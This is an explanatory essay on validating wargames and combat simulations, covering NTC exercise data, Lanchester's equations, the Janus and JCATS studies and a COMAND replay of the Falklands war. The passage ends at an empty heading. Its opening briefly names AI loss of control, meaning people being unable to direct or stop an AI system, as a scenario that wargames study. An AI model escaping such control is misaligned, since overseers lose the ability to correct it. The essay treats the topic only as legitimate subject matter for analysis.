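# Validating wargame results when no exercise can test the scenario

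## What it means to validate a wargame

A wargame is a model of a conflict or crisis in which human players make decisions that change what happens next. Armed forces have used them for centuries to train officers and try out plans. Analysts also use them to think about events with no precedent, such as a nuclear war between great powers or a loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system.

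Validation means checking that a model represents the real world well enough for a stated use. In *Assessing the Validity of Uncertain Models* (2003), Bigelow and Davis call this relatively straightforward when a model rests on settled theories and reliable data. An analyst who doubts a simulated tank battle can look up what tanks did in training or in war. People also run games about leaders fighting a nuclear war, for which there is no such record.

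### Games, simulations and exercises

Perla and Branting (1986) wrote a definition of a wargame for the US Navy in *Wargames, Exercises, and Analysis*, and its two key words are "players" and "decisions". In a small naval game, for example, a Blue team (the home side) sends a carrier through a strait. A Red team, which knows only part of what Blue is doing, moves its submarines. Blue then has to continue from the result, because players can seldom take a move back.

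A combat simulation is a computer model, with or without human players, that calculates the course of a fight from inputs such as force sizes, weapons and terrain. An analyst might enter forty tanks a side, a map and the chance of a hit at each range, and get back the losses for each minute.

In an exercise, real units or organisations carry out their tasks against a simulated threat. For example, a tank company drives across a training area while another company plays the enemy. An instrumented exercise also uses sensors to measure positions, shots and hits. According to Perla and Branting, an exercise can cost up to several orders of magnitude more than a wargame on the same topic. Exercises also run in real time, and the most senior commanders seldom take part.

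A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion in which participants say how they would respond to a scenario. Officials hear that a cyberattack has shut a port, and each explains what their department would do, usually without anyone physically doing it. The UK's Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub places the tabletop exercise on a spectrum from facilitated discussion to the full adversarial wargame. The adversary matters because without one nobody is trying to wreck the plan. Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, the record of a working group of American wargamers, advise organisers to keep the word "wargame" for events that Blue can lose.

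Somebody also has to decide what happens when the submarine fires at the carrier. Deciding the results of players' moves is called adjudication, and it can be done by rules, calculation or an umpire's judgement. In a paper for the same working group, John Hanley describes how the US Naval War College mixed these methods in the 1980s. Officers acting as umpires learned the computer models for their own branch of warfare, learned where those models stopped being reliable, and used their own judgement beyond that point. A wargame's result therefore depends on both the players' choices and the adjudicators' rulings, and either can be unrealistic.

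### Verification, validation and accreditation

Verification means checking that a model does what its designer intended. Davis (1992), in *Generalizing Concepts and Methods of Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Military Simulations*, describes a designer who wants a force ratio to count only the troops at the front line and a programmer who also counts the reserves behind them. The program runs, but it doesn't implement the designer's model.

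Davis also uses the textbook formula for the height of a falling object, which makes the contrast with validation easy to see:

Y(t) = Y(0) − ½gt²

Ignoring air resistance, an object dropped from 10,000 feet, with g at 32 feet per second squared, is at 8,400 feet after ten seconds. A program that returns 8,400 passes verification for that case. Validating it requires dropping a real object and comparing its height with the prediction. A steel ball will come close to the predicted height but a parachutist will not, so the same correct program is valid only for the steel ball.

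Accreditation is an official decision that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. Davis thought approval for a whole class of uses should always be provisional, because a model can be good enough for one comparison of weapons and too crude for the next. The US Department of Defense (DoD) handles verification, validation and accreditation together. DoD (2024) sets the general policy, and DoD's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) covers the models that weapons testers use.

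These terms come from people who build computer models, and they fit wargames awkwardly because the players are part of the mechanism. Wargamers have tended to define validity by procedure instead. Under the working definition of Downes-Martin and colleagues, a valid wargame has objectives that suit gaming, follows its design and ends in an honest, complete report. A British wargamer interviewed in Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *From hobby to classroom* (2025) describes "a craving" in the field for better verification and validation, and takes validation to mean checking whether the method suits the research question. A game could meet all these sensible standards and still be wrong about the world, because none of them requires comparing the game with the world. They leave out external validity, the degree to which a result found in a game holds outside it. Published work on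 the problem is scarce and fragmented, according to the literature review *On Benchmarking and Validation in Wargames*.

### Two definitions of validation

The American military historian Trevor Dupuy gives the strictest definition. In *Military History and Validation of Combat Models* (1990), he defines validation as proving that a model's outputs are consistent with the real activity it represents. Correct code, sound internal logic and the approval of one experienced officer do not count as validation. The model has to reproduce past battles, and Dupuy offered rules of thumb for how closely. It should get the winner right about four times out of five. Averaged over five historical scenarios, its casualty rates and advance rates should each fall within a factor of about 1.5 of the historical average. If the real forces lost an average of 2 per cent of their strength a day, the model's average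 would have to be between about 1.3 and 3 per cent.

Hodges (1991), in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*, starts from Hugh Miser and Edward Quade's 1988 definition of a valid model as one that represents its subject in a way that is "adequate for the purposes of the study". He complained that writers on validation tend to quote this definition and then forget about the purposes. Under the definition, the analyst has to say what the model is for before anyone can choose a test. If it is meant to predict, its predictions have to survive a series of varied checks. A model used to train a headquarters staff is instead tested by whether the staff learn the right behaviour, and some deliberate unrealism may even help. Hodges preferred to call this second kind of check "evaluation", so that "validation" would keep its force. The distinction mattered in practice because, in his judgement,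 almost all the central models of combat analysis were unvalidated and most always would be.

Dupuy and Hodges ask for much the same thing when a game is used for prediction, but they disagree about games with no past cases to test them against. Under Dupuy's definition, nobody can validate a game about nuclear war, whereas Hodges's definition allows that the same game might be adequate for finding a flaw in a plan, even if it is useless as a forecast. However, a sponsor can exploit Hodges's more permissive definition by declaring a modest purpose, passing the modest test that goes with it, and later quoting the result as if it were a prediction.

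Davis separates three properties that such a sponsor would be treating as one. A model has descriptive validity if it can explain events after they happen, structural validity if it contains the right parts and processes, and predictive validity if it can predict events to a known accuracy. Good models of a whole campaign often have the first two but lack the third, because they account for the outcome well only once the orders and the weather are on record.

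### A game and a single play of it

Hanley, in his paper for Downes-Martin and colleagues, distinguishes a game from one play of it to clear up a confusion about what a wargame can show. Baseball is a game, and the match between the Yankees and the Astros on 18 October 2017 was one play. The rules of baseball can be sound even if one match is almost no help in predicting the score of the next. A play can itself be invalid, as when a team loses on purpose. The equivalent in a wargame is a player whose real aim is to protect a weapons programme.

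If a crisis game ends in war, its designers can learn very little from that one play about how likely the game is to end that way. The first play could end in war even if the true chance were only one in five. One war in one play gives a 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of war that runs from 2.5 to 100 per cent.

Playing again narrows the interval, but plays with returning players are not independent, because those players learn from earlier plays. New players avoid that problem but bring different habits. More seriously, every play shares the same scenario, rules and style of adjudication. If thirty of a hundred plays end in war, the designers have learned something about their game. Another thousand plays would not establish its external validity, meaning whether real crises would go the same way.

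Hanley instead sees repeated plays as a way to fill out a tree of choices and consequences, with each play tracing one path. Analysts can search the tree for moves that keep working and for positions where neither side could do better by changing course alone. Even a single play can expose a plan that an intelligent opponent would defeat. Hanley also rejects the idea that a computer simulation is more valid because it gives the same answer every time. Wars, like wargames, do not repeat themselves. Identical output helps with verification because a second analyst can reproduce the run, but it does not show that the answer is right.

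### Where evidence comes from

The following kinds of evidence stand roughly in order of how directly somebody measured the thing in question.

1. A weapons test measures the physical event. Born (1994), in *A Two-Phased Approach to Model Validation*, describes checking a model's components against technical intelligence and then the whole model against data from operational flights, on matters such as detecting and tracking a target.
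2. An instrumented exercise measures units full of people. Analysts have compared tank-battle simulations with records from the US Army's National Training Center in this way. Nobody is trying to kill anyone, and safety rules limit what the units may do.
3. A past battle is the real thing, badly recorded. The accounts conflict, the weapons are out of date, and any one battle may have been a fluke.
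4. Repeated play shows how far a result depends on who was playing, inside one set of rules.
5. Another model shows whether a second team, working separately, would represent the problem in the same way. Disagreement is a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, since both teams may have borrowed the same assumption.
6. Expert opinion needs no measurement at all. Davis notes that experts often misdescribe how they themselves make decisions, and that most have never faced the situations analysts ask them about.

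Dupuy would have ranked past battles highest. He argued that tests and exercises lack the most important component of combat, which is fear in a lethal environment. His best evidence came from David Rowland, a British operations research analyst. In British field trials with simulated fire, defending riflemen almost always stopped an attack, but historically, attacks had usually succeeded. Rowland studied more than a hundred small-unit battles from the Boer War and the two World Wars. He found that real fire reduced troops' performance by a further factor of seven to ten compared with the trials. Hanley cites similar comparisons by Wayne Hughes, a retired US Navy captain, in which exercise and combat data differ by factors of three, five, seven or more.

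Exercises are more useful for validation than Dupuy concluded. A modeller can correct for the gap between exercises and combat once someone has measured it, and Rowland needed the trials to find it. Exercises also measure things that fear may affect less, such as how long a column takes to form up. Dupuy said that errors in historical data are generally far below a factor of two, but this was his own estimate, and he offered no data for it in the talk. Davis denied that the kinds of evidence have any natural ranking, and the best kind does depend on the question. A flight test is the better guide to a radar, while a past battle is the better guide to infantry under fire. The first three kinds on the list are of little use for studying a president's choice in a nuclear crisis, which leaves the bottom half.

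### Face validation

Face validation, the usual way of collecting expert opinion, means asking knowledgeable people whether a model or its results look right. A US Army pamphlet quoted by Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, describes the method as subject to the experts' biases and as a starting point for fuller validation. Lawrence says that the fuller validation very rarely follows, and that in decades in the field he has never seen a written report of a face validation. His institute's business is historical data, so he has an interest in validation against historical data as the alternative, but his complaint is specific and easy to check.

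Reviewers catch gross errors quickly. Davis imagines one who needs thirty seconds to notice that a model has armies advancing 150 kilometres a day for ten days, when the historical figure against opposition is about 20. Reviewers are much worse at catching errors they share.

Dupuy recounts that in the early 1960s, analysts at NATO's military headquarters in Europe ran a combat model called ATLAS on the German invasion of Western Europe in May 1940. In the model, the Allies finished on the Rhine. This looked reasonable because, by Dupuy's account, the Allies had more men and more and better tanks, and a panel of officers shown only those inputs might well have approved the result. In reality, France fell in about six weeks. The analysts then tried to calibrate the model by adjusting its inputs until its output fit the known data, but on the next run the Allies reached Berlin. The analysts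 said they were satisfied with the model and dismissed 1940 as out of date.

Dupuy blamed the model's inability to represent German strategy or the difference in fighting quality between the armies. He was probably right, although the 1940 campaign happened only once, and under his own rules a model should be tested against several battles before anyone judges it. Face validation has a further drawback for wargames, because people run them partly in the hope of being surprised, and surprising results are the most likely to look wrong to an expert.

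### The cycle of research

Perla and Branting proposed rotating between analysis, wargames and exercises because each method has weaknesses. Their example was a carrier group that must operate within reach of Soviet submarines. Analysts first calculate quantities such as the chance of sinking a submarine before it fires, and identify which sensor and weapon figures matter most. A wargame then puts commanders and civilian officials in charge. The officials may refuse to send the carriers or may change the rules for opening fire, and Red may do something the calculation left out. Next the Navy tries the operation at sea, measures the real values and discovers which manoeuvres its crews cannot perform. Those measurements go back into the calculation, and the cycle starts again.

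CNA's *The Cycle of Research* (2021), from the research centre where Perla and Branting wrote, divides the work the same way: games find questions, analysis develops theories, and exercises supply the practical limits. Perla's *Wargaming and The Cycle of Research and Learning* (2022) also includes real operations and history in the cycle. A game designer writing in War on the Rocks explains that games need the other methods because they cannot credibly predict how a new weapon will perform. In practice, the methods are often not combined. CNA staff, also in War on the Rocks, say they have combined them when their sponsors were open to it, and they blame the Pentagon's separate "stovepipes" for keeping analysis and wargaming apart.

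Better management could fix that, but it could not supply a missing exercise. In the carrier example, people correct their assumptions using numbers from ships at sea. A government can rehearse the procedures for a nuclear crisis, down to the phone calls, but the leader taking part knows that no missiles are coming.

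## Tank-battle simulations compared with exercise data

Tank crews at the US Army's National Training Center (NTC) in California fight an opponent who shoots back, though they too know that nobody is trying to kill them. Sensors record where they drive, when they fire and what they hit. In the late 1980s Lester Ingber, a physicist, compared these records with the output of a tank-battle simulation. About thirty years later Andrew Cady, a doctoral student at RAND, an American research organisation, put NTC measurements into a newer simulation to see how much its results would change. Few cases are easier to validate, because tanks are easy to count and the exercise repeats nearly every month.

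### How the centre produces data

The NTC covers more than 1,000 square miles of the Mojave Desert. As Cady (2018) explains in *Using the National Training Center Instrumentation System to Aid Simulation-Based Acquisition*, the center holds about ten training rotations a year, each with two weeks of mock combat for a visiting brigade. Two battalions of the 11th Armored Cavalry Regiment are based there and play the enemy full time. They know the ground and drive vehicles that the Army has altered to look like Russian T-80 tanks and BMP infantry fighting vehicles.

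Vehicles and soldiers carry the Multiple Integrated Laser Engagement System (MILES). When a gunner fires, the system sends a record of the shooter, place, weapon and time to a central database, and the weapon emits an eye-safe laser beam coded with its type. If the beam reaches sensors on another vehicle, a device there reads the code and calculates the probability that this weapon would destroy this target. The device then assigns one of six results: a near miss, a hit without effect, the loss of the radio, the gun or the ability to move, or complete destruction. Trainers later reactivate vehicles marked as destroyed with special lasers they call "god guns".

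Satellite positioning tracks everyone's position. Until about 2010, each vehicle reported its position every six seconds. Later it reported only after moving 25 metres, or after ten minutes if it stayed put. Artillery has no laser, so a central computer calculates where the shells would land and whom they would kill.

A kill at the National Training Center (NTC) is only partly an observation. The crew did find the target, aim and fire, but whether the shot counts as a kill depends on probabilities programmed into the system beforehand. A simulation that uses similar probabilities will tend to match the NTC results on this point, even if those probabilities are wrong for real shells.

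### What the lasers and records miss

A laser beam travels in a straight line and arrives instantly, so a gunner does not need to aim ahead of a moving target. Dust, smoke, rain, camouflage netting and undergrowth block it. The beam spreads and weakens with distance, which roughly imitates the difficulty of a long shot but also makes hits oddly hard to score at close range. Lasers represent machine guns poorly, and Cady restricted his study to tank and mechanised infantry companies because their data were the most reliable.

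The records are weakest on misses. The database logs shots and hits separately and does not record where missed shots landed. From the centre's early days into the 2000s, analysts could pair only about 30 per cent of shots and hits. Staff at the centre told RAND in 2016 that the figure for hits had risen to 60 to 80 per cent. An analyst estimating how often a tank hits what it aims at has to infer the target of every gunner who missed.

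The tracking system can follow 3,300 vehicles and soldiers at once, which Cady estimates is less than half the number of vehicles taking part. Some vehicles share an identity number. Crews testing their lasers generate shots and hits that look like fighting. In bright sun, a crew may not see the small rotating light on a vehicle it has just killed and may keep shooting at it.

Exercise data would have limits even with better sensors. A two-week exercise is too short to wear out soldiers and equipment as a long campaign does. Units rarely practise jamming because it would interfere with civilian radio. Visiting units come to learn, so they try risky things and improve as they go, which is good training but makes stable measurement harder.

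Researchers have been trying to get reliable measures from NTC data almost since the centre opened. Cady describes two master's theses at the Naval Postgraduate School on how tightly a unit concentrates its vehicles. David Dryer (1989) measured the radius around the unit's centre that contained a quarter of its vehicles, and found a significant relationship with each side's losses. A year later, Parker counted the vehicles within a fixed radius and found no significant relationship. The battles may have differed, but a result that depends on how concentration is defined is a poor standard for judging a simulation.

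### Lanchester's square law

Comparing a recorded battle with a simulated one takes some way of summarising both. The usual starting point is a pair of equations that the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914. He assumed that every surviving unit can aim at any enemy unit, so that a side's losses per minute depend on how many enemies are still shooting:

dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bB

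B and R are the numbers of Blue and Red units. The effectiveness of a Blue unit, b, is the number of Red units it destroys per minute, and r is the same for Red. Dividing the first equation by the second gives bB dB = rR dR, and integrating that gives a quantity that stays fixed throughout the battle:

bB² − rR² = constant

Under the square law, a side's fighting strength is its effectiveness multiplied by the square of its numbers, so doubling the number of tanks increases strength as much as making each tank four times as effective.

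Suppose 100 Blue tanks fight 60 equally effective Red tanks until one side is destroyed. The constant is 100² − 60², or 6,400. Its square root is 80, so Blue wins with 80 tanks left, having lost 20 and destroyed 60.

If each Red tank is three times as effective, Red's strength rises to 3 × 60², or 10,800, against Blue's 10,000. Red wins with √(800/3), or about 16, tanks left.

The second result is fragile. Red needs an advantage of about 2.8 to break even, so if the true figure is 2.5 instead of 3, Blue wins with about 32 tanks left. An error of one-sixth in this single input changes the winner, and few combat measurements are accurate to within one-sixth.

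Lanchester also considered fire aimed at an area rather than at particular targets. Losses then depend on the number of targets in the area as well as the number of shooters, and a force's strength is proportional to its numbers rather than to their square. The same battle between 100 and 60 equal units would leave Blue with 40 survivors.

Real battles rarely follow either pattern, because units hide behind hills, arrive late or retreat. Cady reviews attempts to fit the equations to Kursk, the Ardennes, Iwo Jima and the Inchon campaign in Korea, and reports that nearly all of them matched poorly until the researchers transformed the equations or added variables. The US National Academies call the equations useful in a classroom but largely irrelevant to the Defense Department's own modelling, which uses computer simulations. Ingber used an extended version of them for the narrower purpose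 of reducing two sets of battle records to numbers he could compare.

### Ingber's comparison with Janus(T)

Janus(T) was an Army combat simulation in which human players on two sides moved units over a digital map, knowing only part of what the enemy was doing. The computer calculated who saw whom, who fired and who died, using random draws, so the same plan could end differently. Ingber led the Army contract to check Janus(T) against NTC records. He published the comparison with Fujio and Wehner in *Mathematical comparison of combat computer models to exercise data* (1991) and returned to it in *Statistical Mechanics of Combat and Extensions* (1993).

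Ingber (2006), in *Ideas by Statistical Mechanics (ISM)*, goes through the procedure again:

1. The team took battles from the NTC and set them up in Janus(T) with the same terrain and the same tactics.
2. It fitted one set of equations, a version of Lanchester's with random noise added, to the exercise data and to the simulation data.
3. It compared the means and variances of the two over the course of the battle.

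The variances matter because each NTC battle happens only once, while Janus gives a spread of results. A difference between one exercise and one run could be due to chance. A better check is whether the exercise result could plausibly have come from the simulation's spread.

Bowman and Ingber, in *Canonical Momenta of Nonlinear Combat*, write out the equation for Blue tanks (BT) facing Red tanks (RT) and Red armoured personnel carriers (RBMP):

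ΔBT/Δt = x₁RT + y₁(RT × BT) + x₂RBMP + y₂(RBMP × BT) + noise

The x terms represent aimed fire and have the form of the square law. The y terms represent area fire. The random noise grows with the number of Blue tanks. Four similar equations cover Red tanks, Red carriers, Blue carriers and Blue vehicles armed with TOW anti-tank missiles. A program then searches for the coefficients that make the recorded losses most probable.

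Bowman and Ingber print one such fit, which keeps the aimed-fire and noise terms and drops area fire. The fit uses sixty snapshots from six Janus simulation runs from about 1988, not from missions at the NTC. Each run was sampled every five minutes from the 30th to the 75th minute. Bowman and Ingber admit that the forces were barely large enough for the method.

The coefficients are a reason for caution. Taken at face value, they mean that one Blue missile vehicle destroyed Red tanks about 400 times as fast as one Blue tank did. Bowman and Ingber say that losses in these runs came at a fairly constant rate. When every count falls steadily, the data contain little information about which weapon caused which losses, so quite different coefficients could produce nearly the same curves. For the same reason, agreement between two steadily falling curves may be only weak evidence that the simulation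 behind one of them is accurate.

The judgment that the comparison succeeded also comes from Ingber, who led the project, developed the mathematics and wrote the fitting software. He says the work gave the Army confidence. His involvement doesn't make the judgment wrong, but an independent team repeating the comparison on new battles would be much better evidence.

Even a perfect match would have tested only part of what happens in a battle. The tactics came from the exercise, so Janus had to reproduce the resulting losses but did not have to predict which valley a commander would attack through. Crisis wargames are usually run to study such choices.

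A simulation that matched the exercise would also have shared its assumptions. According to Bowman and Ingber, in the late 1980s the NTC placed the sensors on its mock T-72 tanks so that no American weapon could kill one from the front. Almost any weapon could kill an American missile vehicle. In the Gulf War of 1991, American M1 tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles destroyed large numbers of Iraqi vehicles and lost almost none. A simulation that reproduced the NTC of 1988 would have forecast that war poorly, although Iraqi crews were not Soviet ones and the NTC had meant to present a hard opponent.

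### Cady's experiment with JCATS

Janus developed into the Joint Conflict and Tactical Simulation, or JCATS, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory launched in 1997. According to its promotional brief, JCATS has more than 350 users within the Defense Department and 30 foreign nations. When Cady chose JCATS, he described Janus as extensively validated and cited Ingber's 1991 comparison as part of the evidence. That comparison checked Janus rather than JCATS, and was done by the people who ran the project.

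In a 2002 validation of JCATS, twenty-two experts watched 424 tests and scored the simulation from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether it adequately represented fighting in a city. The Institute for Defense Analyses published a report on this face validation, so written records of the practice exist, although Christopher Lawrence has never seen one. Cady points out that such a survey is weak because the experts may not agree on what city fighting should look like.

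The numbers inside JCATS have a mixed history. Its builders took many hit probabilities from weapons tests by manufacturers and the Army, as reported on public websites, and some of those websites appear to have copied each other. Ballistics figures came from another simulation. Cady wanted to replace some of these inputs with what crews do at the NTC, and he measured four things:

- Hit probability is the chance that a shot hits its target at a given range, depending on whether the shooter and the target are moving. Cady estimated it at steps of 500 metres.
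- Rate of fire is how fast a weapon fires at its busiest, taken over a window of 20 seconds.
- Dispersion is the typical distance from one vehicle to its nearest neighbour in the same unit.
- Speed is how fast the centre of a company moves while it is in contact with the enemy.

The figures for infantry fighting vehicles looked irregular, so he replaced the hit probabilities of tanks only.

Cady's test scenario was a Russian-style attack on an American battalion near Jekabpils, a town in Latvia. The sides started 10 kilometres apart and fought for 30 simulated minutes. He built five versions, varying how the Americans defended, how many enemy companies attacked and how far everyone could see. He ran each version 30 times with the standard inputs and 30 times with the measured ones, for a total of 300 runs.

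Blue did better than Red in every version under both sets of inputs, but its margin shrank. Averaged over the five versions, Blue lost about 12 weapon systems with the standard inputs and about 21 with the measured ones. Red's losses fell from about 83 to 71. Blue had been destroying nearly seven Red systems for each one it lost, and now destroyed about three and a half. (Cady's text gives Blue's losses as 11.6 and 19.3, which appear to be worked back from his regression and not averaged from the runs.)

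The regression estimates in Cady show where the fighting changed:

| Outcome | Standard inputs | Measured inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Blue's share of all kills | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Blue losses per minute | 2.9 | 4.9 |
| Red losses per minute | 18.0 | 13.7 |
| Blue shots per minute | 73 | 122 |
| Red shots per minute | 89 | 78 |
| Total Blue shots | 420 | 391 |
| Total Red shots | 365 | 830 |

Red fired slightly more slowly but took more than twice as many shots in total, presumably because more of its vehicles survived long enough to keep firing. The measured inputs also made more difference in larger attacks. When Cady added two enemy companies to the central version, the measured inputs roughly doubled the number of Blue systems that Red destroyed, from 14 to 29. With two fewer companies than in the central version, the increase was 39 per cent.

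How much the choice of inputs matters depends on what the results are for. Either set would give the same answer to an officer who only wants to know which side comes out ahead in this scenario, but the two would give different answers to an official deciding how many tanks to buy or whether a new one is worth the money. Cady had the official in mind, and he warns that the standard inputs could lead the Army to underrate enemy armour.

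That warning depends on the measured inputs being closer to the truth, which the 300 runs did not test. The runs show that JCATS is sensitive to its inputs, but not that either version agrees with combat, because Cady did not compare the simulated Latvian battle with any real one. All the main effects were statistically significant, but this means only that changing the inputs moved the results by more than the simulation's own random variation.

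The measured inputs may not be right for Latvia, because the "T-80" crews at the NTC are Americans who fight on the same ground every month, against visitors who may be seeing it for the first time. Some of Red's improvement may come from that practice rather than from anything a Russian battalion would bring. Cady acknowledges that the data reflect "an extremely skilled and cunning enemy", and he advises running both sets of inputs, one as an optimistic case and the other as a hard one. This is sensible advice for someone buying a tank, who wants it to do well in both cases, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know which case is more likely.

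He also changed all four kinds of input together, so we can't tell from the results which one caused the problem. If he had varied them one at a time, the Army would have known which measurement to improve first.

A direct validation would be more like Ingber's project. An analyst would choose NTC battles that had not been used to set the inputs, run each one many times in JCATS, and compare the simulated losses with the recorded ones. Success would show that JCATS can reproduce NTC battles, but not that it can reproduce real combat.

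### From tests and exercises to combat

A weapon's measured performance tends to drop over successive stages of testing and use. It is highest on a test range, because the crew is calm and the target cooperates. The builders of JCATS knew this and asked experts to review the hit probabilities, and the experts reduced many of them. When two officers used JCATS to recreate the 1876 Battle of the Little Bighorn, they took the rifles' accuracy from field tests and acknowledged that the figures were probably too high for combat. They also found that the standard data gave one weapon a better chance of hitting a moving target than a stationary one. The Dupuy Institute says that combat models used to estimate ammunition needs tend to "run hot", and optimistic hit rates would be one obvious cause.

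An exercise adds confusion, difficult terrain and an opponent who makes his own decisions, and combat adds fear. In Cady's experiment, replacing the standard inputs with the measured ones multiplied Blue's losses by about 1.7. In the volume by Downes-Martin and colleagues, Hanley cites Wayne Hughes for much larger factors, of three to seven or more, between exercise and combat. The comparison is rough because the two figures measure different things, but it suggests that the gap Cady could study, between standard inputs and exercise data, is smaller than the gap between exercises and combat.

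The square law gives some idea of when such a factor matters. If fear makes both sides a seventh as effective, b and r shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio stays the same. The 100 tanks still beat the 60 and still have 80 left, but the battle takes seven times as long. An analyst could therefore ignore the factor when predicting who wins, but ignoring it would badly overstate how many tanks are destroyed in the first hour.

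This result holds only if the battle consists entirely of shooting. Attackers take about the same time to cross open ground however badly the defenders aim, so fire that would have hit 70 out of 100 attackers now hits about ten, and the other 90 arrive. This may partly explain the gap David Rowland found between British field trials and real attacks. The result also changes if fear affects one side more than the other, as it might when only one side has been bombarded for weeks. In the earlier example, Red's 60 tanks no longer win if their advantage falls from 3 to 2.7.

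The correction to exercise data depends on the weapon, the task and the troops, so no single number works for every case. The correction has to come from combat data.

Recent models show how easily modelers can overlook the question. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (2025) describes a program that generates plans for tank and infantry units and simulates them. It takes the results of fighting from American combat-power tables and treats a platoon as eliminated once it is down to 0.3 of its starting strength. The program may be useful for comparing plans, but its plans can be no better than those tables. *Aggregate combat modeling using high-resolution simulation* (2026) uses a detailed simulation to study a simpler, aggregate model. The simpler model can be quick and convenient, but if the detailed one has optimistic hit rates, the simpler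 one will inherit them.

Combat data good enough to correct a tank simulation are rare. The best-known attempt to collect such data followed the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February 1991, when American armoured cavalry destroyed much of an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. Cady recounts that a team of modellers arrived about two weeks later. They interviewed the American soldiers twice, checked their memories against logs and recordings, and walked the battlefield to examine vehicle tracks, wrecks and spent casings. The memories did not always match the recordings, and the team could not always tell what had destroyed an Iraqi vehicle or when.

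The modellers then rebuilt the battle in a simulation called SIMNET, and had to force the program to follow the historical course of events. Their need for this calibration suggests that SIMNET would not have produced the battle by itself. Other analysts later replicated the battle in Janus. The resulting database is valuable, but it describes one very lopsided fight. The Americans had thermal sights that worked through the sand, while the Iraqis had older tanks and poor training and had been bombed for weeks. Analysts cannot learn from it how the American tanks would do against a better enemy. For that, they need more than one battle, and some have turned to whole campaigns such as the Falklands war.

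## Replaying the Falklands war in a campaign simulation

In April 1982 Argentina occupied the Falkland Islands, a British territory in the South Atlantic. Britain sent a naval task force and landed troops at San Carlos on 21 May, and the Argentine forces on the islands surrendered on 14 June. The war was short and well documented, and both sides used missiles, submarines and jets, so it is well suited to checking a model of a whole campaign. *Representation of Historical Events in a Military Campaign Simulation Model* (Herington, Lane and colleagues, 2002) describes how British government analysts tried to reproduce the war in a simulation called COMAND.

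### How COMAND works

COMAND (C3-Oriented Model of the Air and Naval Domains) is a combat simulation that runs without human players. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the UK Ministry of Defence, sponsored its development from 1998. The ministry uses it for questions such as how to divide money between weapon systems. COMAND represents the sea and air campaign in some detail and the land campaign only roughly.

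An analyst gives each side a plan made of missions to attack, escort or patrol. Simulated commanders carry out the plan using the information from their sensors and communications. A naval commander who detects a threat compares its strength with his own, then either attacks or moves away and asks for help. Some events switch a force to a different branch of its plan. For example, when the Argentine navy loses a ship, its remaining ships return to port. Random draws decide what the sensors detect and which weapons hit, so the course of the war varies between runs.

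Moffat (2011) explains in *Adapting Modeling & Simulation for Network Enabled Operations* that Dstl validates such models at two levels. Military experts carry out face validation, and the model must also reproduce past conflicts, which for COMAND meant the Falklands war.

### Entering the war into the model

The analysts first collected data on each side's equipment and objectives, the phases of the campaign, the missions of each group of ships, the air campaign and the performance of the weapons. They then chose losses of ships, aircraft and submarines as the results to compare, along with the breakdown of those losses by equipment type and cause. They ran the model 160 times.

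The analysts had to work around parts of the war that COMAND did not model accurately. Bad weather often kept Argentine aircraft on the ground, but aircraft in COMAND fly in any weather, so the analysts lengthened the time each aircraft spent at base between flights to match the actual number of sorties. They had no good data on the ships' anti-aircraft guns, so they made Sea Cat, a common ship-borne missile, more deadly. Argentine patrol aircraft in the model kept taking the shortest route, straight through the British fighter patrols, and the British shot down too many of them, so the analysts invented an air base from which the shortest route was safe.

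Each of these changes is reasonable, and any model of a real war will need similar ones. But the analysts could make them only because they knew how many sorties Argentina had flown and roughly how many patrol aircraft should survive.

### What matched and what did not

Argentine attacks sank six British ships and damaged three more so badly that they played no further part in the war. The analysts counted all nine as lost, seven to bombs and two to Exocet missiles launched from aircraft. Moffat reports that COMAND gave similar totals, with losses occurring at roughly the right times and divided similarly between the carrier group and the ships at San Carlos.

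The comparison for Argentina was less complete. Argentina lost seven ships, but the model included only two of them, the cruiser *General Belgrano* and an intelligence trawler. It also lost 70 aircraft. The analysts left out 36 of these, mostly helicopters and transport aircraft, because COMAND did not represent the type of aircraft or the cause of the loss. The model's aircraft losses were a little higher than the remaining 34.

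Moffat and Herington's team give specific reasons for the differences:

- British ships were lost slightly too early, because COMAND could not apply different rules of engagement in different areas. Once the analysts allowed fighting at South Georgia on 25 April, it also began around the Falklands, some 800 miles away.
- Argentina lost too many aircraft because of a few runs in which British ships survived longer than they really did and kept firing missiles.
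- In about 70 per cent of runs the Argentine submarine *Santa Fe* torpedoed a British ship. In the war, British forces put it out of action before it could attack anyone.
- In some runs a British submarine failed to sink the *Belgrano*. A planned Argentine pincer attack on the carriers then went ahead, with heavy British losses.

The first of these is a fault in the program. The *Santa Fe* result is harder to interpret. COMAND may have made the submarine too dangerous, or the model may be right about the risk and Britain may have been lucky in 1982. The war happened only once, so we can't tell from its outcome which explanation is correct.

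Herington and colleagues conclude that where the model and the war differ, "it is for a good reason". That is too generous, because analysts who know the history can find a good reason for almost any difference. The practical conclusions were more careful: the ministry accepted COMAND for particular kinds of study, with caveats, and the team recommended testing it on larger and more varied conflicts. The work also exposed many coding errors, so it helped verify the software regardless of how well it validated the model.

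### How little one war can show

Moffat says the aim was to see whether the war fell within the spread of the model's runs. He concedes that the war is "just one replication of reality" and may not be typical. A made-up example shows how weak such a test is.

Suppose that the number of British ships lost varies from run to run as a Poisson distribution, the standard description of counts of independent events. A model that averages 5 losses will produce nine or more in about 7 per cent of its runs, and one that averages 15 will produce nine or fewer about as often. By the usual 5 per cent standard, a war with nine losses therefore rules out neither model, although one averages three times as many sinkings as the other. Nine losses are compatible with any average from about 4 to 17. Real losses come in clusters, as in the pincer attack, which widens the range.

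With five similar wars averaging nine losses each, the range would shrink to between about 6.6 and 12. The Falklands war happened only once, but a long campaign can sometimes be divided into shorter periods. *Simulation validation with historic outcomes* does this for a simulation of the Bay of Biscay campaign of the Second World War, in which Allied aircraft hunted German submarines. It treats months with similar conditions as repeated draws from one distribution. This gives the analyst more data, although the months are not fully independent because both sides learned from earlier months.

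### Fitting a model to a known result

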